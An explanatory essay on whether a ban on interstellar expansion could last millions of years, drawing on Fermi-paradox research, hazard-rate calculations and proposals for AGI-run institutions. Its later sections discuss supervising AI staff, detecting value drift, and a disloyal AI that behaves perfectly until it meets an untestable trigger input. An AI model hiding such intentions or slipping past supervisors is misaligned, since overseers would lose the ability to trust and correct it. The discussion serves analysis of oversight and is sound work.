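# Can a ban on expansion last for millions of years? Value drift, lock-in and decay in long-lived institutions

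## What a ban on expansion would have to withstand

A ban on expansion forbids every member of a civilisation from founding settlements beyond the home star system that could support themselves, grow and found others. Humans have never needed one, since nobody has travelled to another star. People trying to explain why searches for extraterrestrial civilisations find nothing have considered whether such a ban might keep an old and capable civilisation at home. Writers on humanity's long-term future have asked whether any institution could keep one policy for millions of years, including a policy of stopping others from leaving. No human institution has lasted more than a few thousand years, so the evidence on both questions is indirect.

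### A galaxy that looks unsettled

The disk of the Milky Way is roughly 10 billion years old, and settlers could cross it in a small fraction of that time. Hart (1975), in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, imagined expeditions to the 100 nearest stars, all within 20 light years of the Sun, after which each colony would send out its own. If nobody paused between trips and the frontier moved at a tenth of the speed of light, settlers would traverse most of the galaxy within 650,000 years. Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, quote that figure and also give a range of 1 million to 100 million years.

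Slower ships lengthen the expansion time less than one might expect. Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues (2019), in *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect*, modelled a frontier that advances in hops. If suitable stars are plentiful, the frontier moves at d/(d/v + T), where d is the length of a hop, v is the speed of the ships and T is the time a new settlement needs before it can launch a ship itself. With hops of 10 light years, ships at 1% of the speed of light and a century of preparation, each hop takes 1,100 years, and the frontier covers the 65,000 light years of Hart's calculation in about 7 million years. Some earlier modellers assumed that populations barely grow and got far longer times, up to 10 billion years in one case. Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. I*, found an error in that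 work and put the maximum below a billion years.

Yet nobody has found a sign of settlement, here or elsewhere. A civilisation that used much of a galaxy's starlight would have to release that energy as heat, which infrared telescopes could detect. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V* (2026) reports a null result for about three million galaxies, including galaxies like the Milky Way out to about 2.3 billion light years. In it, the astronomer Lacki concludes that civilisations on that scale effectively do not exist in the observable universe. The data don't fully support this conclusion, because the search could only exclude galaxies wrapped completely in very cold structures. An earlier search of about 100,000 infrared sources could detect only civilisations that intercept more than 50 to 80% of their galaxy's light, so both searches would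 have missed a thinly settled galaxy.

Our failure to detect other civilisations doesn't prove that any of them has banned expansion. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues modelled settlements that can die out as well as spread, and found that a galaxy can reach a balance in which some regions stay empty for very long periods. Earth could be in one of them. There may also be no other civilisations nearby to detect. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) recombined published estimates for each step from star formation to a detectable civilisation, and got a probability of about 30% that humans are alone in the galaxy.

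If an old civilisation with spaceflight does exist and has not expanded, then either it cannot expand, no part of it has ever wanted to, or some part has wanted to and something stopped it. Haqq-Misra and Baum argue that it cannot, because fast growth exhausts a civilisation's resources, so it either slows down or collapses before it fills the galaxy. Others suppose that civilisations choose to stay small. Hart's objection to this, which still carries weight, is that cultures change. The inhabitants of some planet may have had no interest in visiting Earth in 600,000 BC, but their descendants a thousand years later might have felt differently, and so might the generation a thousand years after that. The lack of interest would have to persist through all of these generations, and in every other civilisation as well. Wright and colleagues call overlooking this the "monocultural fallacy", and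 they also find it in many of the arguments from sustainability.

A ban answers half of Hart's objection. It can hold even if some factions always want to leave, as long as one authority remains willing and able to stop them. In *Our Likely Future Filter*, the economist Robin Hanson treats an entrenched world government that blocks departures as the biggest obstacle to humanity reaching the stars. A ban doesn't answer the other half of the objection, because the authority's own successors may not share its views.

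To explain the silence of the whole galaxy, bans would also have to stop almost every civilisation from expanding. Sandberg and colleagues point out that, in explanations of this type, a mechanism that stopped only 99% of civilisations would hardly help, since the remaining 1% would be enough to fill the sky. How many civilisations would adopt a ban is a separate question from how long a single ban could last.

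### Two ways for a ban to end

A civilisation can repeal its ban on expansion or stop caring about it. Somebody can also break the ban by getting a ship away while the authority still intends to enforce it.

Much of the worry about change from within concerns value drift, which happens when the goals an institution or civilisation acts on change over time in ways its founders did not intend. After enough generations, the staff of an agency set up to stop starships might care mostly about its budget or some cause its founders never heard of, and let the ban lapse. A ban can also end without drift. If the founders provided for a review after ten thousand years, a civilisation that lifts the ban at that review has done what they intended.

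The opposite condition is lock-in. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), published by the research organisation Forethought, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define it as a change from notable uncertainty about some feature of the long-term future to a state where only a much smaller set of outcomes has any real probability. They mean the probability that a very well-informed observer would give after watching millions of civilisations like ours. They compare this with the definition in the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), in which lock-in happens when key aspects of a civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change".

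The two definitions can give different results if the ban's guardians could repeal it tomorrow but will certainly never wish to. Under Ord's wording, whether the ban is locked in depends on whether the guardians count among the people for whom change has to be impossible. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reject the wording for that reason. Under their own definition the ban is locked in, because the observer would predict that it lasts. They admit that their definition doesn't distinguish a rash commitment from one that a society reached after long thought. That limitation matters little for the question of how long a ban will hold, and their definition is the more useful one here.

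Enforcement of a ban can fail even if the government's goals stay fixed. Hanson, in *Will World Government Rot?*, uses "rot" for a kind of decay familiar from software. Rot is the slow loss of flexibility and competence in a complex system as unrevised parts and dependencies accumulate. As programmers keep altering a large program to meet new needs, parts that used to be separate come to depend on one another, and each further change takes more work, until the owners give up and write a new program from scratch. In a government that keeps a ban, rot would weaken the ability to detect and stop attempts to break it. A badly decayed government might also collapse, ending the ban.

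A ban finally breaks when an escape occurs, meaning a departure that founds a settlement the enforcer can never bring back under the rule. A launch that patrols intercept does not count as an escape, nor does a colony that a later expedition forces to come home.

If a ban on expansion fails, the failure may be permanent. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give as one example of lock-in a future in which many independent groups send out waves of colonists in different directions, until no one can ever again coordinate them all. The ban therefore has to hold every year, because the people who want to leave may need to succeed only once.

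### How low the risk must be

The hazard rate, written h, is the chance per year that the ban ends, given that it has lasted so far. If h stays the same, the ban gets through any one year with probability 1 − h, and through T years with that number multiplied by itself T times. For small h this comes to

S(T) = exp(−hT)

where S(T) is the probability that the ban still holds after T years. Setting S(T) to one half gives h = 0.693/T. A ban with an even chance of lasting a million years therefore needs a hazard rate of about 7 in 10 million per year, and one with an even chance of lasting a hundred million years needs about 7 in a billion. An even chance is not much to ask of something that is supposed to be permanent, and higher confidence costs a good deal more. The table gives the highest hazard rate per year that meets each target; the last row is the half billion years for which, on Hanson's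 figure, Earth can still support advanced life.

| Time the ban should last | 50% chance | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million years | 7 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 million |
| 100 million years | 7 in a billion | 1 in a billion | 1 in 10 billion |
| 500 million years | 1.4 in a billion | 2 in 10 billion | 2 in 100 billion |

Kipping, Frank and Scharf (2020) found in *Contact Inequality* that the lifetimes of past human civilisations fit a constant hazard rate, with a mean lifetime of 336 years. This means a chance of ending of about 3 in 1,000 each year, some 4,000 times too high for an even chance of lasting a million years. They warn that their list of civilisations is neither representative nor unbiased, and a civilisation's fall is not the same event as the end of one of its rules. Still, a ban would need to be more than a hundred times as durable as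 ordinary political arrangements to last a million years.

A constant rate is a simplification. Kipping and colleagues defend it for the lifetimes of technological civilisations partly because it fits the fossil record of biological families reasonably well, out to 400 million years. They also mention that the rate could fall over time, because a civilisation that has lasted long has presumably acquired habits that help it survive, or rise, because its power to destroy itself grows with its technology. If the rate varies, the sum of the yearly rates replaces hT in the formula, and the targets in the table become averages over the whole period.

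The hazard rate h is the rate at which drift, repeal and collapse together end the ban plus the rate at which escapes end it, so h stays high if either rate is high, even if the other is zero. If no ship could ever slip past the enforcer, but there were a 1 in 100,000 chance each year that the enforcer's goals would turn against the ban, the ban would still have only an even chance of lasting 69,000 years.

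A hazard rate is the number of serious attempts per year multiplied by the chance that each one succeeds. With one serious attempt a year, a ban has an even chance of lasting a million years only if each attempt's chance of success is below about 7 in 10 million. With a thousand attempts a year the limit falls to 7 in 10 billion, and with one attempt a century it rises to 7 in 100,000. An enforcer can lower the hazard rate by making attempts rarer (through persuasion, say, or control over the materials for a starship) or less likely to succeed. The same calculation applies to change from within, where the attempts are campaigns for repeal or efforts to take over the agency that enforces the rule.

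Nobody could confirm a success rate that low from the enforcer's record alone. Astronomers who search many galaxies and find nothing face the same statistical problem, and *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies* (2026) uses the standard rule that if N cases show no event, one can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below 3/N. If an enforcer has stopped all of a thousand attempts, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. At one attempt a year, a ban with that failure rate has an even chance of ending within about 230 years. Lowering the limit to 7 in 10 million would take more than four million attempts, all of them stopped. Confidence in a ban therefore has to rest on knowledge of how the enforcement works, at least until the ban is very old.

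Bans would have to be much more reliable to explain why the galaxy is quiet even though it is inhabited. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, distinguish loud civilisations, which expand and visibly change the space they occupy, from quiet ones. They calculate that fewer than about 1 in 10,000 quiet civilisations can ever turn loud if we are to expect even one other quiet civilisation in the history of our galaxy. If each of them were quiet because of a ban lasting a million years, the hazard rate could be no higher than about 1 in 10 billion per year.

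### What an old ban can tell an observer

All of this assumes that the hazard rate is known, but for a real ban it would not be. Putting a best guess at the rate into the formula gives the wrong answer, often by a wide margin.

Suppose we know only that a ban's failure rate is between zero and 1% per year, with every value equally likely. To find the chance that the ban lasts a million years, we should calculate the chance of survival at each possible rate and average the results. Ord (2023) does this in *The Lindy Effect* for any range from zero to a maximum K, and over a long period T the average is about 1/(KT), which here is 1 in 10,000. Using the average rate of 0.5% instead would give exp(−5,000), which is effectively zero. Nearly all of the 1 in 10,000 chance comes from the possibility that the rate is below about 3 in a million per year, which is the lowest 0.03% of the range. A ban's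 chance of lasting a million years therefore depends almost entirely on how much credence we give to extremely low rates, and hardly at all on what a typical ban is like.

The same mathematics applies to a population of bans that differ in durability. Suppose 1,000 civilisations each have a ban, and the hazard rate is 1 in 1,000 per year for 999 of the bans and 1 in 10 million for the last. After 20,000 years, almost certainly only the strong ban remains. The average hazard rate among surviving bans has then fallen from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10 million, although no individual ban has become stronger. *A stochastic evolutionary model generating a mixture of exponential distributions* (2015) gives the general rule for two such groups, which is that the failure rate of the mixture keeps falling towards the rate of the more durable group.

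Ord's paper takes its name from the observation that for many kinds of thing, such as books in print, the longer one has lasted, the longer it is likely to continue. Ord shows that this pattern can appear just because the fragile ones have dropped out, although people often take it as a sign that age toughens things. If a ban has lasted ten million years, that is therefore good evidence that its own hazard rate is low, but not that most bans last or that a new one will. In the example above, an observer who found the one surviving ban could not tell whether it began as one of a thousand or one of a million.

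Any real encounter would make this worse, because long-lived things are over-represented among whatever exists at a given moment. Kipping and colleagues compare this to an old forest, where trees that reach a thousand years might be 1% of all the trees that ever grow but 10% of those standing on any one day. The silence around us also doesn't show that bans usually hold. In the model of Hanson and colleagues, loud civilisations prevent others like ours from arising in the regions they take over, so if a ban had failed nearby long ago, we might not be here to notice.

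Uncertainty about a ban's risk of failure improves its prospects only under certain conditions, and Ord describes two that matter for institutions. The first concerns risks that rise with age, as they would if the enforcing government decayed. If the risk rises in proportion to some power of the ban's age, even a high power, and we are unsure of its scale, old bans still have better prospects than young ones. If it rises exponentially, as the human death rate does in later life, old bans lose that advantage. A ban's prospects therefore depend at least as much on how fast its enforcer decays as on whether it decays.

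The other condition is that the hazard rate must be able to come arbitrarily close to zero. Suppose something about institutions, such as drift that nobody can fully suppress, keeps every ban's hazard rate above 1 in 100,000 per year. Then no ban has more than about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting a million years, and the chance of lasting a hundred million years is effectively nil.

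## The case that a single government could keep the ban

Robin Hanson has given the fullest account of how one institution might keep a ban for millions of years. In his scenario, a single government takes control of a star system, forbids colonies at other stars, and lasts so long that its society adapts to it. Hanson set this out on his blog, Overcoming Bias, while asking what would have to be true if some UFOs were alien spacecraft. Such aliens could cross interstellar space and would have had millions of years to settle the galaxy, yet the galaxy looks untouched. He has also applied most of the argument to humanity's future, where it doesn't depend on UFOs.

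### One government before the first colony

Over the last few centuries, human organisations have grown larger and more complex, and more decisions have moved to higher levels. Hanson thinks this growth is the main source of faster innovation, and so of wealth. He expects it to continue until there is a civilisation-wide government, a single authority whose rules bind every part of a civilisation. He sees early signs in the few conquerors who came close, in the United Nations, which exists by consent, and in the elite culture shared by regulators around the world, which works like a world government on many issues. He thinks stronger and more formal forms of world government are likely within centuries.

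A star system is a convenient size for such a government. Light takes about four hours to travel from the Sun to Neptune, so orders and reports arrive quickly, and Hanson holds that an authority could see and shoot at almost anything in the system. But sending a question to a colony 25 light years away and getting an answer would take 50 years. Once independent colonies at other stars can grow as fast as the home system, a single government becomes hard to found, and an existing one becomes harder to maintain. Hanson thinks humanity will probably found one before any colonies reach that point.

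*We shouldn't colonize mars until we have a world government*, a dialogue on the forum LessWrong, argues that nobody should colonise even Mars until a world government exists and has the technology to manage the colonies, because the limit on the speed of light would permanently split settlers into competing factions. Mars is a poor example, since a radio message gets there in 22 minutes at most. Hanson's deadline comes only with colonies at other stars, which allows far more time.

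A few centuries of growth in organisations don't show that the growth will end in a single government. Several large powers could keep balancing one another indefinitely. Hanson accepts in *Our Likely Future Filter* that our civilisation may fall before one forms, but he expects the same trends in whatever civilisation replaces it. In the Overcoming Bias discussion of that post, a reader objected that even ancient Egypt lasted only three or four thousand years. A defender of Hanson's position replied that a stable, restrictive government might appear only after civilisation has risen and fallen many times.

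Every cycle also gives somebody a chance to leave, which weakens that reply. Suppose each cycle has a chance p of producing an independent interstellar colony and a chance q of producing a lasting government, and never produces both. The chance that the government comes first is then q/(p + q). If one cycle in ten sends out colonists and one in a hundred produces a lasting government, the government comes first only about 9% of the time. More cycles make it more likely that one of the two will happen, but they don't change the odds of which comes first. Hanson's scenario therefore requires lasting governments to be easier to achieve than interstellar colonies. That may be so for a civilisation at our level, since a world government requires no new physics or engineering, but forming a government first doesn't guarantee that it will last.

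### Why it would forbid colonies

Hanson concludes that a simple ban would be far easier for such a government than letting people leave and trying to rule them from home. Ruling them might involve heavy surveillance, political officers in every colony and the threat of destruction from a distance. *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, another post on Overcoming Bias, argues that this would be hard because distant colonies could not wait for central approval of their decisions, and colonists could not take part in government as equals without drastically slowing it. If just one group of descendants broke free and kept expanding, it could cancel out the government's success with all the others. This danger grows as colonies become more numerous, scattered and advanced. A commenter on Overcoming Bias added that a governor and garrison sent 25 light years away would wait generations for relief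 or supplies, and asked why they should go on obeying.

Hanson gives several reasons why a world government would want a ban. He argues that shared moral norms matter more in politics than in private life, so the government would gain legitimacy by enforcing the norms most people hold. It might outlaw advanced artificial intelligence, computer emulations of brains or nuclear-powered spaceships, and colonists could evade all of these rules. They could also undo its policies on population and economic competition, by letting their numbers explode or by outcompeting industries at home. Their values might drift, and fear of such drift is one reason Hanson expects people to want global governance. Independent colonies would also lower the standing of the leaders at home. *Our Likely Future Filter* adds the military worry that the colonists' descendants might soon become strange and powerful enough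 to contest control of Earth.

This is the most convincing part of the scenario. The motives are familiar, and they don't all depend on one another, so a ban could survive the loss of any one of them. If people stopped caring about brain emulations, for instance, the leaders would still want to protect their status.

A government would also have a strong motive to lift the ban. Hanson admits that a civilisation that stays at home would be at a great disadvantage if it ever met one that had expanded. He puts that meeting perhaps a billion years away and expects the authorities to care more about immediate problems, or to deny that expanding aliens exist. Any one generation of leaders might well do this, but the ban will last only if every later generation makes the same choice, including those living when the meeting is much closer.

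### The government as a mountain

A government and the society under it usually adapt to each other. Hanson argues that the ban could last if the government's structure and main principles changed much more slowly than anything else, because society would then do most of the adapting. He compares such a government to a mountain, which stays the same while the living things at its foot and near its peak adapt to their different surroundings. Over millions of years, people who deal with different parts of the government would develop customs and moral intuitions that fit those parts, and the ban would come to feel legitimate to them. Because their world would be so stable, their minds might also become less general and more specialized for a narrow range of situations.

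If this works, attempts to leave or to repeal the ban become rarer, which lowers the hazard rate. People's values keep changing, but the government steers the change.

*Our Likely Future Filter* describes another source of stability. Once a civilisation has discovered all possible technology, nobody will surprise its government with a new kind of ship or weapon. The government then no longer has to be flexible or inventive. It only has to maintain the abilities it has and keep control of the home planet.

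Both mechanisms take effect late. The mountain effect requires a government that already changes more slowly than its society, so it can make an old government more secure but can't explain how a young one survives its first ten thousand years. Most people would then still have the intuitions of an earlier age, when leaving was at least imaginable. Technology would probably still be advancing too, and a reply in the discussion of *Our Likely Future Filter* points out that starships could become much cheaper over the coming millennia. People would therefore be most willing to break the ban when it was new, which is also when the price of starships would be falling fastest.

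The comparison is also weak for old governments, because a government consists largely of its officials, whose customs evolve along with everyone else's, whereas a mountain is not made of the creatures that live on it. Over a million years, a patrol service might adapt to keep its staff comfortable. Hanson makes a similar point against other people's predictions of permanence in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, an Overcoming Bias review of a book by the philosopher William MacAskill. He observes that firms, clubs, cities and nations are roughly immortal, yet their values often change greatly, and he doubts that immortal machines would keep their values either. He does regard powerful central authorities as the more likely route to fixed values, so the two positions are compatible, but the review gives no example of an organisation whose values stayed fixed.

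A reader of *Our Likely Future Filter* raised the same objection. Hanson believes that cultures drift and decay when they have no competitors, and a world government would have none, yet he thinks it might keep one policy for half a billion years. In his reply, Hanson agrees that culture probably decays without competition. In his UFO scenario, the government has even accumulated pointless agencies and strained excuses for waste, and decay has left it with little flexibility. He is betting that such a government could become incompetent at nearly everything and still stop ships from leaving. That is possible if stopping ships is a simple, routine task, but the mountain effect gives no reason to think that it is.

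### From an empty sky to a ban

Hanson also argues in the other direction, from what astronomers see to a ban. If UFOs are alien craft, their makers can evidently travel between stars, so inability can't explain why they haven't expanded. In another Overcoming Bias post, Hanson reasons that a tiny fraction of such a civilisation could have rebuilt the whole galaxy in a tiny fraction of the time available. Nobody has done so, so either no part of the civilisation has the slightest inclination to expand or it has a rule against expansion. A complete lack of interest would be surprising, because most living things and most human cultures have spread into new territory when they could. Many independent parts would find it much harder to agree on a rule, so Hanson infers that the civilisation acts as a unified whole.

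Without the UFOs the inference has nothing to start from, since an empty sky is also what we would see if nobody were there. Hanson's essay *UFOs*, written for a wider audience on the same blog, lists four possible explanations of a universe that looks dead:

- Aliens are so rare that the nearest are too far away to see or to have reached us.
- They are common but can't travel between stars or make large visible changes.
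- They are common and travel everywhere, but enforce rules against visible changes.
- They are rare but arise in small clumps, and the first civilisation in a clump can control the others.

Only the last two include anything like a ban. Hanson finds universal rules too much like a conspiracy theory for his taste. The astronomer Milan Ćirković gives a more general reason to distrust them in *Fermi's Paradox* (2009), where he prefers explanations that need few independent causes. He reviews a proposal that all civilisations slip into permanent totalitarianism, perhaps to avoid destroying themselves, and objects that this would have to happen separately on every inhabited planet. He adds that some totalitarian states might expand aggressively.

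Hanson avoids the problem by assuming that living planets are clumped together. In his scenario, life began on a planet he calls Eden, and a rock carried it to the crowded cluster of young stars in which the Sun formed. Several planets there received life, and they may be the only living planets in a million galaxies. One of them produced a civilisation millions of years before Earth did, so only that civilisation has to keep a ban for the sky to look as it does. This scenario requires more assumptions. In June 2021 Hanson estimated on Overcoming Bias that each of four steps had at least a 10% chance, given the ones before it: life reached Earth in this way, a sibling star produced a long-lived civilisation, that civilisation restrained itself and came here to restrain others, and it then behaved as UFOs seem to. The chance of all four is therefore at least 1 in 10,000. The ban is part of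 the third step, and Hanson judged that step's 10% without calculating it.

Hanson calls the full scenario the best he has been able to come up with, and says he is not claiming that it makes alien UFOs more likely than not. The June 2021 post goes further, ranking aliens and hoaxes as the most likely explanations of the hardest cases. One reader in the Overcoming Bias comments preferred the simpler idea that any advanced aliens are too far away, while others attributed the sightings to ordinary objects or optical illusions. The argument about institutions does not depend on the UFOs, as *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict* says outright, because humans may well try to stop parts of their own civilisation from expanding whether or not anyone else has. Without the UFOs, though, the argument loses its only supposed example of a ban that has lasted.

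Some old civilisations might stay at home without a rule. *Against the Empire* (Ćirković 2008) argues that advanced civilisations will probably consist of minds that no longer reproduce biologically, and that they will lose the urge to fill every available space. Such a civilisation would try to use local resources more efficiently. Fusion in stars converts less than 1% of their mass into usable energy, while the gravity of a burnt-out star offers at least ten times as much, so a compact "city-state" could live near its home for a very long time. Staying home without a rule requires every faction to remain content, which is the assumption Hart attacked. A ban can cope with a few dissenters, and would be much easier to keep in a society that mostly fit Ćirković's description.

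### The permitted expedition

A ban at home does not stop life on other planets from one day building starships. Hanson's imagined government therefore makes an exception to its ban and sends an expedition to a sibling planet, in this case Earth, to watch for a civilisation that might expand and to stop it if necessary. The government has reason to fear that its own envoys might slip away and found a colony, or come to side with the people they were sent to restrain.

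To prevent this, planners at home make most of the important decisions before the expedition leaves. The crew depends on equipment from home and has very little ability to make more or gather resources the planners didn't foresee. Political officers watch the administrators, who have strict rules of engagement and little discretion. Hanson thinks these restrictions could explain why UFOs seem to accomplish so little.

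They may not be enough to prevent an escape. In Hanson's story the expedition waits near Earth for perhaps millions of years. If its home were 1,000 light years away, the government would learn of a mutiny 1,000 years after it happened, and any response would take at least another 1,000 years to arrive. The government could then control the crew only if they couldn't live without supplies from home. But an outpost that can keep itself running for a million years already has much of what a colony needs. Otherwise it needs regular shipments, and each is another interstellar flight to control. The outpost's chance of breaking away adds to the hazard rate of the whole ban. Even at one in a million per year, it would have an even chance of breaking away within about 700,000 years, however secure the home system was.

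Hanson's own later judgement counts against the exception. In *Our Likely Future Filter*, he considers a future in which interstellar expeditions remain under Earth's permanent control, and dismisses it as "crazy hard". A small observation post should be easier to control than a growing colony, though the distance and the communication delay are the same. Ćirković's city-states, which might fetch resources from nearby systems without settling them, would run a similar risk of losing control on every trip.

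A government could keep a stricter ban and send nobody. It would then be unable to restrain its neighbours, and they might eventually surround it, but the ban would have one less way to fail. Hanson's scenario includes the exception to explain visitors, and the case for a lasting ban is stronger without it.

### Containment by neighbours

A different proposal puts the enforcers outside the civilisation that wants to expand. Parkinson (2004), in *Thoughts on the Evolution of Consciousness*, suggests that less aggressive species stop "galaxy conquering" ones early, because the peaceful species can communicate by radio faster than the conquerors can travel. Suppose a species launches ships at a tenth of the speed of light. News of the launch reaches a listener 50 light years away after 50 years, while the ships need 500, so the listener and its allies have 450 years to prepare.

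Containment doesn't require a world government anywhere, or self-restraint from every civilisation. If one of the neighbours loses interest or decays, others may still act. In these respects it is less fragile than Hanson's scenario, which depends on a single authority. But radio can only warn the neighbours. They still need weapons or ships that can stop an expanding species, and they must keep them for millions of years without using them to expand. Ćirković objects in a 2009 review that containment, too, needs the same behaviour from many separate civilisations, and that astronomers should have noticed the large engineering works of at least some of them.

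The neighbours must also exist early enough to stop an expansion. If the first civilisation in a galaxy to build starships wants to expand, there is nobody to contain it, and it could settle most of the galaxy before a second one appears.

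## The case that machine-run institutions could keep it

Hanson's government depends on officials, whose customs and loyalties change along with everyone else's. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe an institution that could do without human officials. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, would let people build institutions that pursue a chosen goal for millions of years, perhaps trillions. The AI wouldn't need to be more intelligent than people.

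The goal could be almost anything. Their examples include making all decisions democratically, honouring a particular religion and enforcing a ban on certain weapons, and a ban on expansion is the same kind of rule. They claim only that such an institution is feasible if its founders put enough effort into it, not that anyone is likely to build one.

### Recording what the founders meant

A written rule captures only part of what its authors wanted. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give the example of the Bible. Its authors still influence the world, but they left too little information about their views for anyone to work out what they would have thought about moral problems that arose from later technology. A ban on expansion would have a similar problem. Suppose the founders forbid settlements at other stars, and 100,000 years later somebody wants to send a telescope to the nearest star,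 along with machines that can repair it using local rock. Those machines could probably also build a second telescope, and the text of the ban may not make clear whether they count as a settlement.

The proposed solution is to store the goal in a mind that can answer questions. If it becomes possible to run a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer (whole-brain emulation), the institution could preserve the founders themselves and ask them. Otherwise it could preserve an AI that had discussed the rule and many borderline cases with the founders at length, and had collected enough data about them to predict their views on other cases. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman prefer the AI because human goals are partly selfish and human values drift in ways that a new design could avoid. Copies of one person, for example, might come into conflict over whose happiness comes first.

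### Copies and error correction

Computers can copy digital data exactly, so a stored mind need not fade as a tradition does. A machine can keep several copies of the data, compare them regularly and restore any that differ from the majority. The chance that random damage alters the majority falls exponentially as the number of copies grows. More efficient error-correcting codes give the same protection with a small, fixed proportion of extra storage.

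The same method protects calculations. The institution breaks a long computation into steps, runs each step on several machines, and passes the most common result to the next step. To keep the overall error rate constant, the hardware for each step has to grow only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. Going from a million steps to a trillion doubles the hardware needed for each step.

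An earthquake could destroy a data centre and every copy inside it, so the institution would also need copies in many different places. Suppose it keeps ten, each with a 1% chance of being destroyed in any year, and replaces every lost copy by the end of the year. If the accidents are independent, the chance of losing all ten in a given year is 1 in 100 billion billion. Only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could then wipe out the goal.

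Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman quote Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of causing human extinction or a permanent collapse. At that rate, roughly 1 in a million per year, a ban would have only a 37% chance of lasting a million years even if nothing else threatened it. They expect a machine-run civilisation to do much better. Biological diseases couldn't infect it. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by filling the air with dust that blocks sunlight for years, and machines could run on nuclear power or stored energy until the dust cleared.

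This is the most secure part of the argument, since it mostly extends methods that engineers already use. However, a ban does remove one safeguard. The institution in *AGI and Lock-in* would spread to a few neighbouring star systems to survive the death of the Sun. A strict ban would rule this out, so all the institution's copies would depend on one star. That would matter over billions of years but hardly at all over one million.

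### Judging new cases

Error correction ensures that data stay the same and programs run as written, but as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge, it can't prevent those programs from changing an AI's goals. An AI that enforces a ban has to learn about new ships, new factions and new hiding places. This learning wouldn't change its goals if they were stored in a separate file. But human values seem to be a mixture of habits and intuitions that new experiences can shift, and an AGI's values might be similar. The concepts in a goal can also change meaning. A ban that binds "every member of the civilisation" would become weaker if the enforcer came to see some new kind of mind as an outsider.

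The proposed remedy assumes that some AIs may drift. When a hard case comes up, the institution starts a fresh copy of the original interpreter, briefs it on what it needs to know, and follows its ruling. The copy has had no earlier experiences that could have changed its goals. The briefing could still influence the ruling, especially if the world had changed so much that the copy needed a long one. The institution would therefore start several copies, give them the evidence in different orders, let some of them comment on how to brief the others, and have them discuss the case.

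Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest three signs that an interpreter has drifted:

- Its ruling plainly contradicts the stored goal.
- A less informed copy, after hearing an accurate summary of its reasoning, is confident that it has broken a rule the copy never wanted broken.
- Its ruling depends on something that it agrees should be irrelevant, such as the order in which it heard the arguments.

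If an argument kept corrupting or dividing the copies, the institution could refuse to consider it. It could choose a safe, if not ideal, option and use simpler AIs to recognise the argument and keep it away from the other AIs. At the extreme, it could halt philosophy, technology and social change so that new cases rarely arose.

A ban on expansion suits this strategy better than most goals do. When its interpreters disagree, an institution that enforces a ban can always refuse permission to leave. A mistaken refusal might be unjust or wasteful, but it leaves the ban intact. An institution devoted to human happiness has no obviously safe choice when its interpreters disagree.

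### Supervising the staff

The institution couldn't reset every AI every day, because some jobs need experience. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman would often reset AIs on short tasks to a thoroughly tested state. On longer tasks, copies with less exposure to the subject would supervise the AI that did the work. For example, an AI engineer might spend years on a new engine, while copies that had spent far less time on it had to approve every design. These supervisors might not know whether each decision was the best one, but they could block any that looked catastrophic. They might also be able to read the engineer's thoughts, if researchers find good enough ways to interpret them. To counter random drift, the institution could have many AIs with slightly different backgrounds judge the same question and follow the majority.

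Digital staff would also be much easier to test than human officials. A human patrol service might have to wait millions of years to face the four million launch attempts it would need to prove itself by its record alone. A digital service could simulate that many launches against copies of its patrols and repeat the test after every change.

The results would apply only to situations that the testers could simulate. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that some inputs would be out of reach, because they take too long to simulate or because they are easy to recognise but hard to produce. For example, anyone can check the prime factors of a very large number by multiplying them, but the testers might have no way to find them. A disloyal AI could behave perfectly until it saw such an input. The three researchers suggest supervising an AI whenever it meets something that the testers could not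 have shown it, and examining its internal workings for hidden intentions. Both precautions depend on how well the supervisors understand what they observe.

### An institution that needs no supporters

Many governments have fallen because their own soldiers or officials launched a coup or allowed one to succeed. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that an institution whose AIs did all the essential work, from commanding its forces to producing its energy, would not face this danger. Its opponents couldn't bring it down by going on strike, so they would have to attack it. A dominant institution, with uncontested military and economic power, could make far more loyal AIs than it had opponents.

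The institution could even assign an AI to watch each person. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent computing power that probably matched or exceeded a human brain's, so watching one person all year would have cost about $88,000, several times the world's output per person. The price of computation has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. Even at the slowest of those rates, the cost would drop to about $2,400 after twenty years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman doubt that so much surveillance would be necessary. They think the institution might only have to prevent extremely destructive weapons, rival powers and unauthorised space travel.

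They consider the arguments about preserving information and resisting attack solid. They are less certain that AIs would remain faithful to the goal. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they can't identify and rule out every possible source of drift. They are most confident about millions of years on Earth, since the institution could then give up economic growth and new technology. Leaving aside alien civilisations, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, and consider the case strong enough to support a probability of at least 20%.

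A ban on expansion falls within the part they are most sure of, because it keeps everyone at home and is compatible with complete stagnation. But these figures are judgements about whether stability is possible at all, not estimates of any particular institution's hazard rate, and the first one built could be much less stable than the best one possible.

### Eleven judges with one flaw

A majority vote protects the ban only if the voters make their mistakes independently. Suppose eleven AIs rule on one application to launch a ship each year, each is wrong 1% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong when at least six of them are, and the chance of that is

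P = Σ C(11, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99¹¹⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 6 to k = 11

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges out of eleven. This comes to about 4 in 10 billion. In a million years of such decisions, the expected number of wrong rulings is 0.0004.

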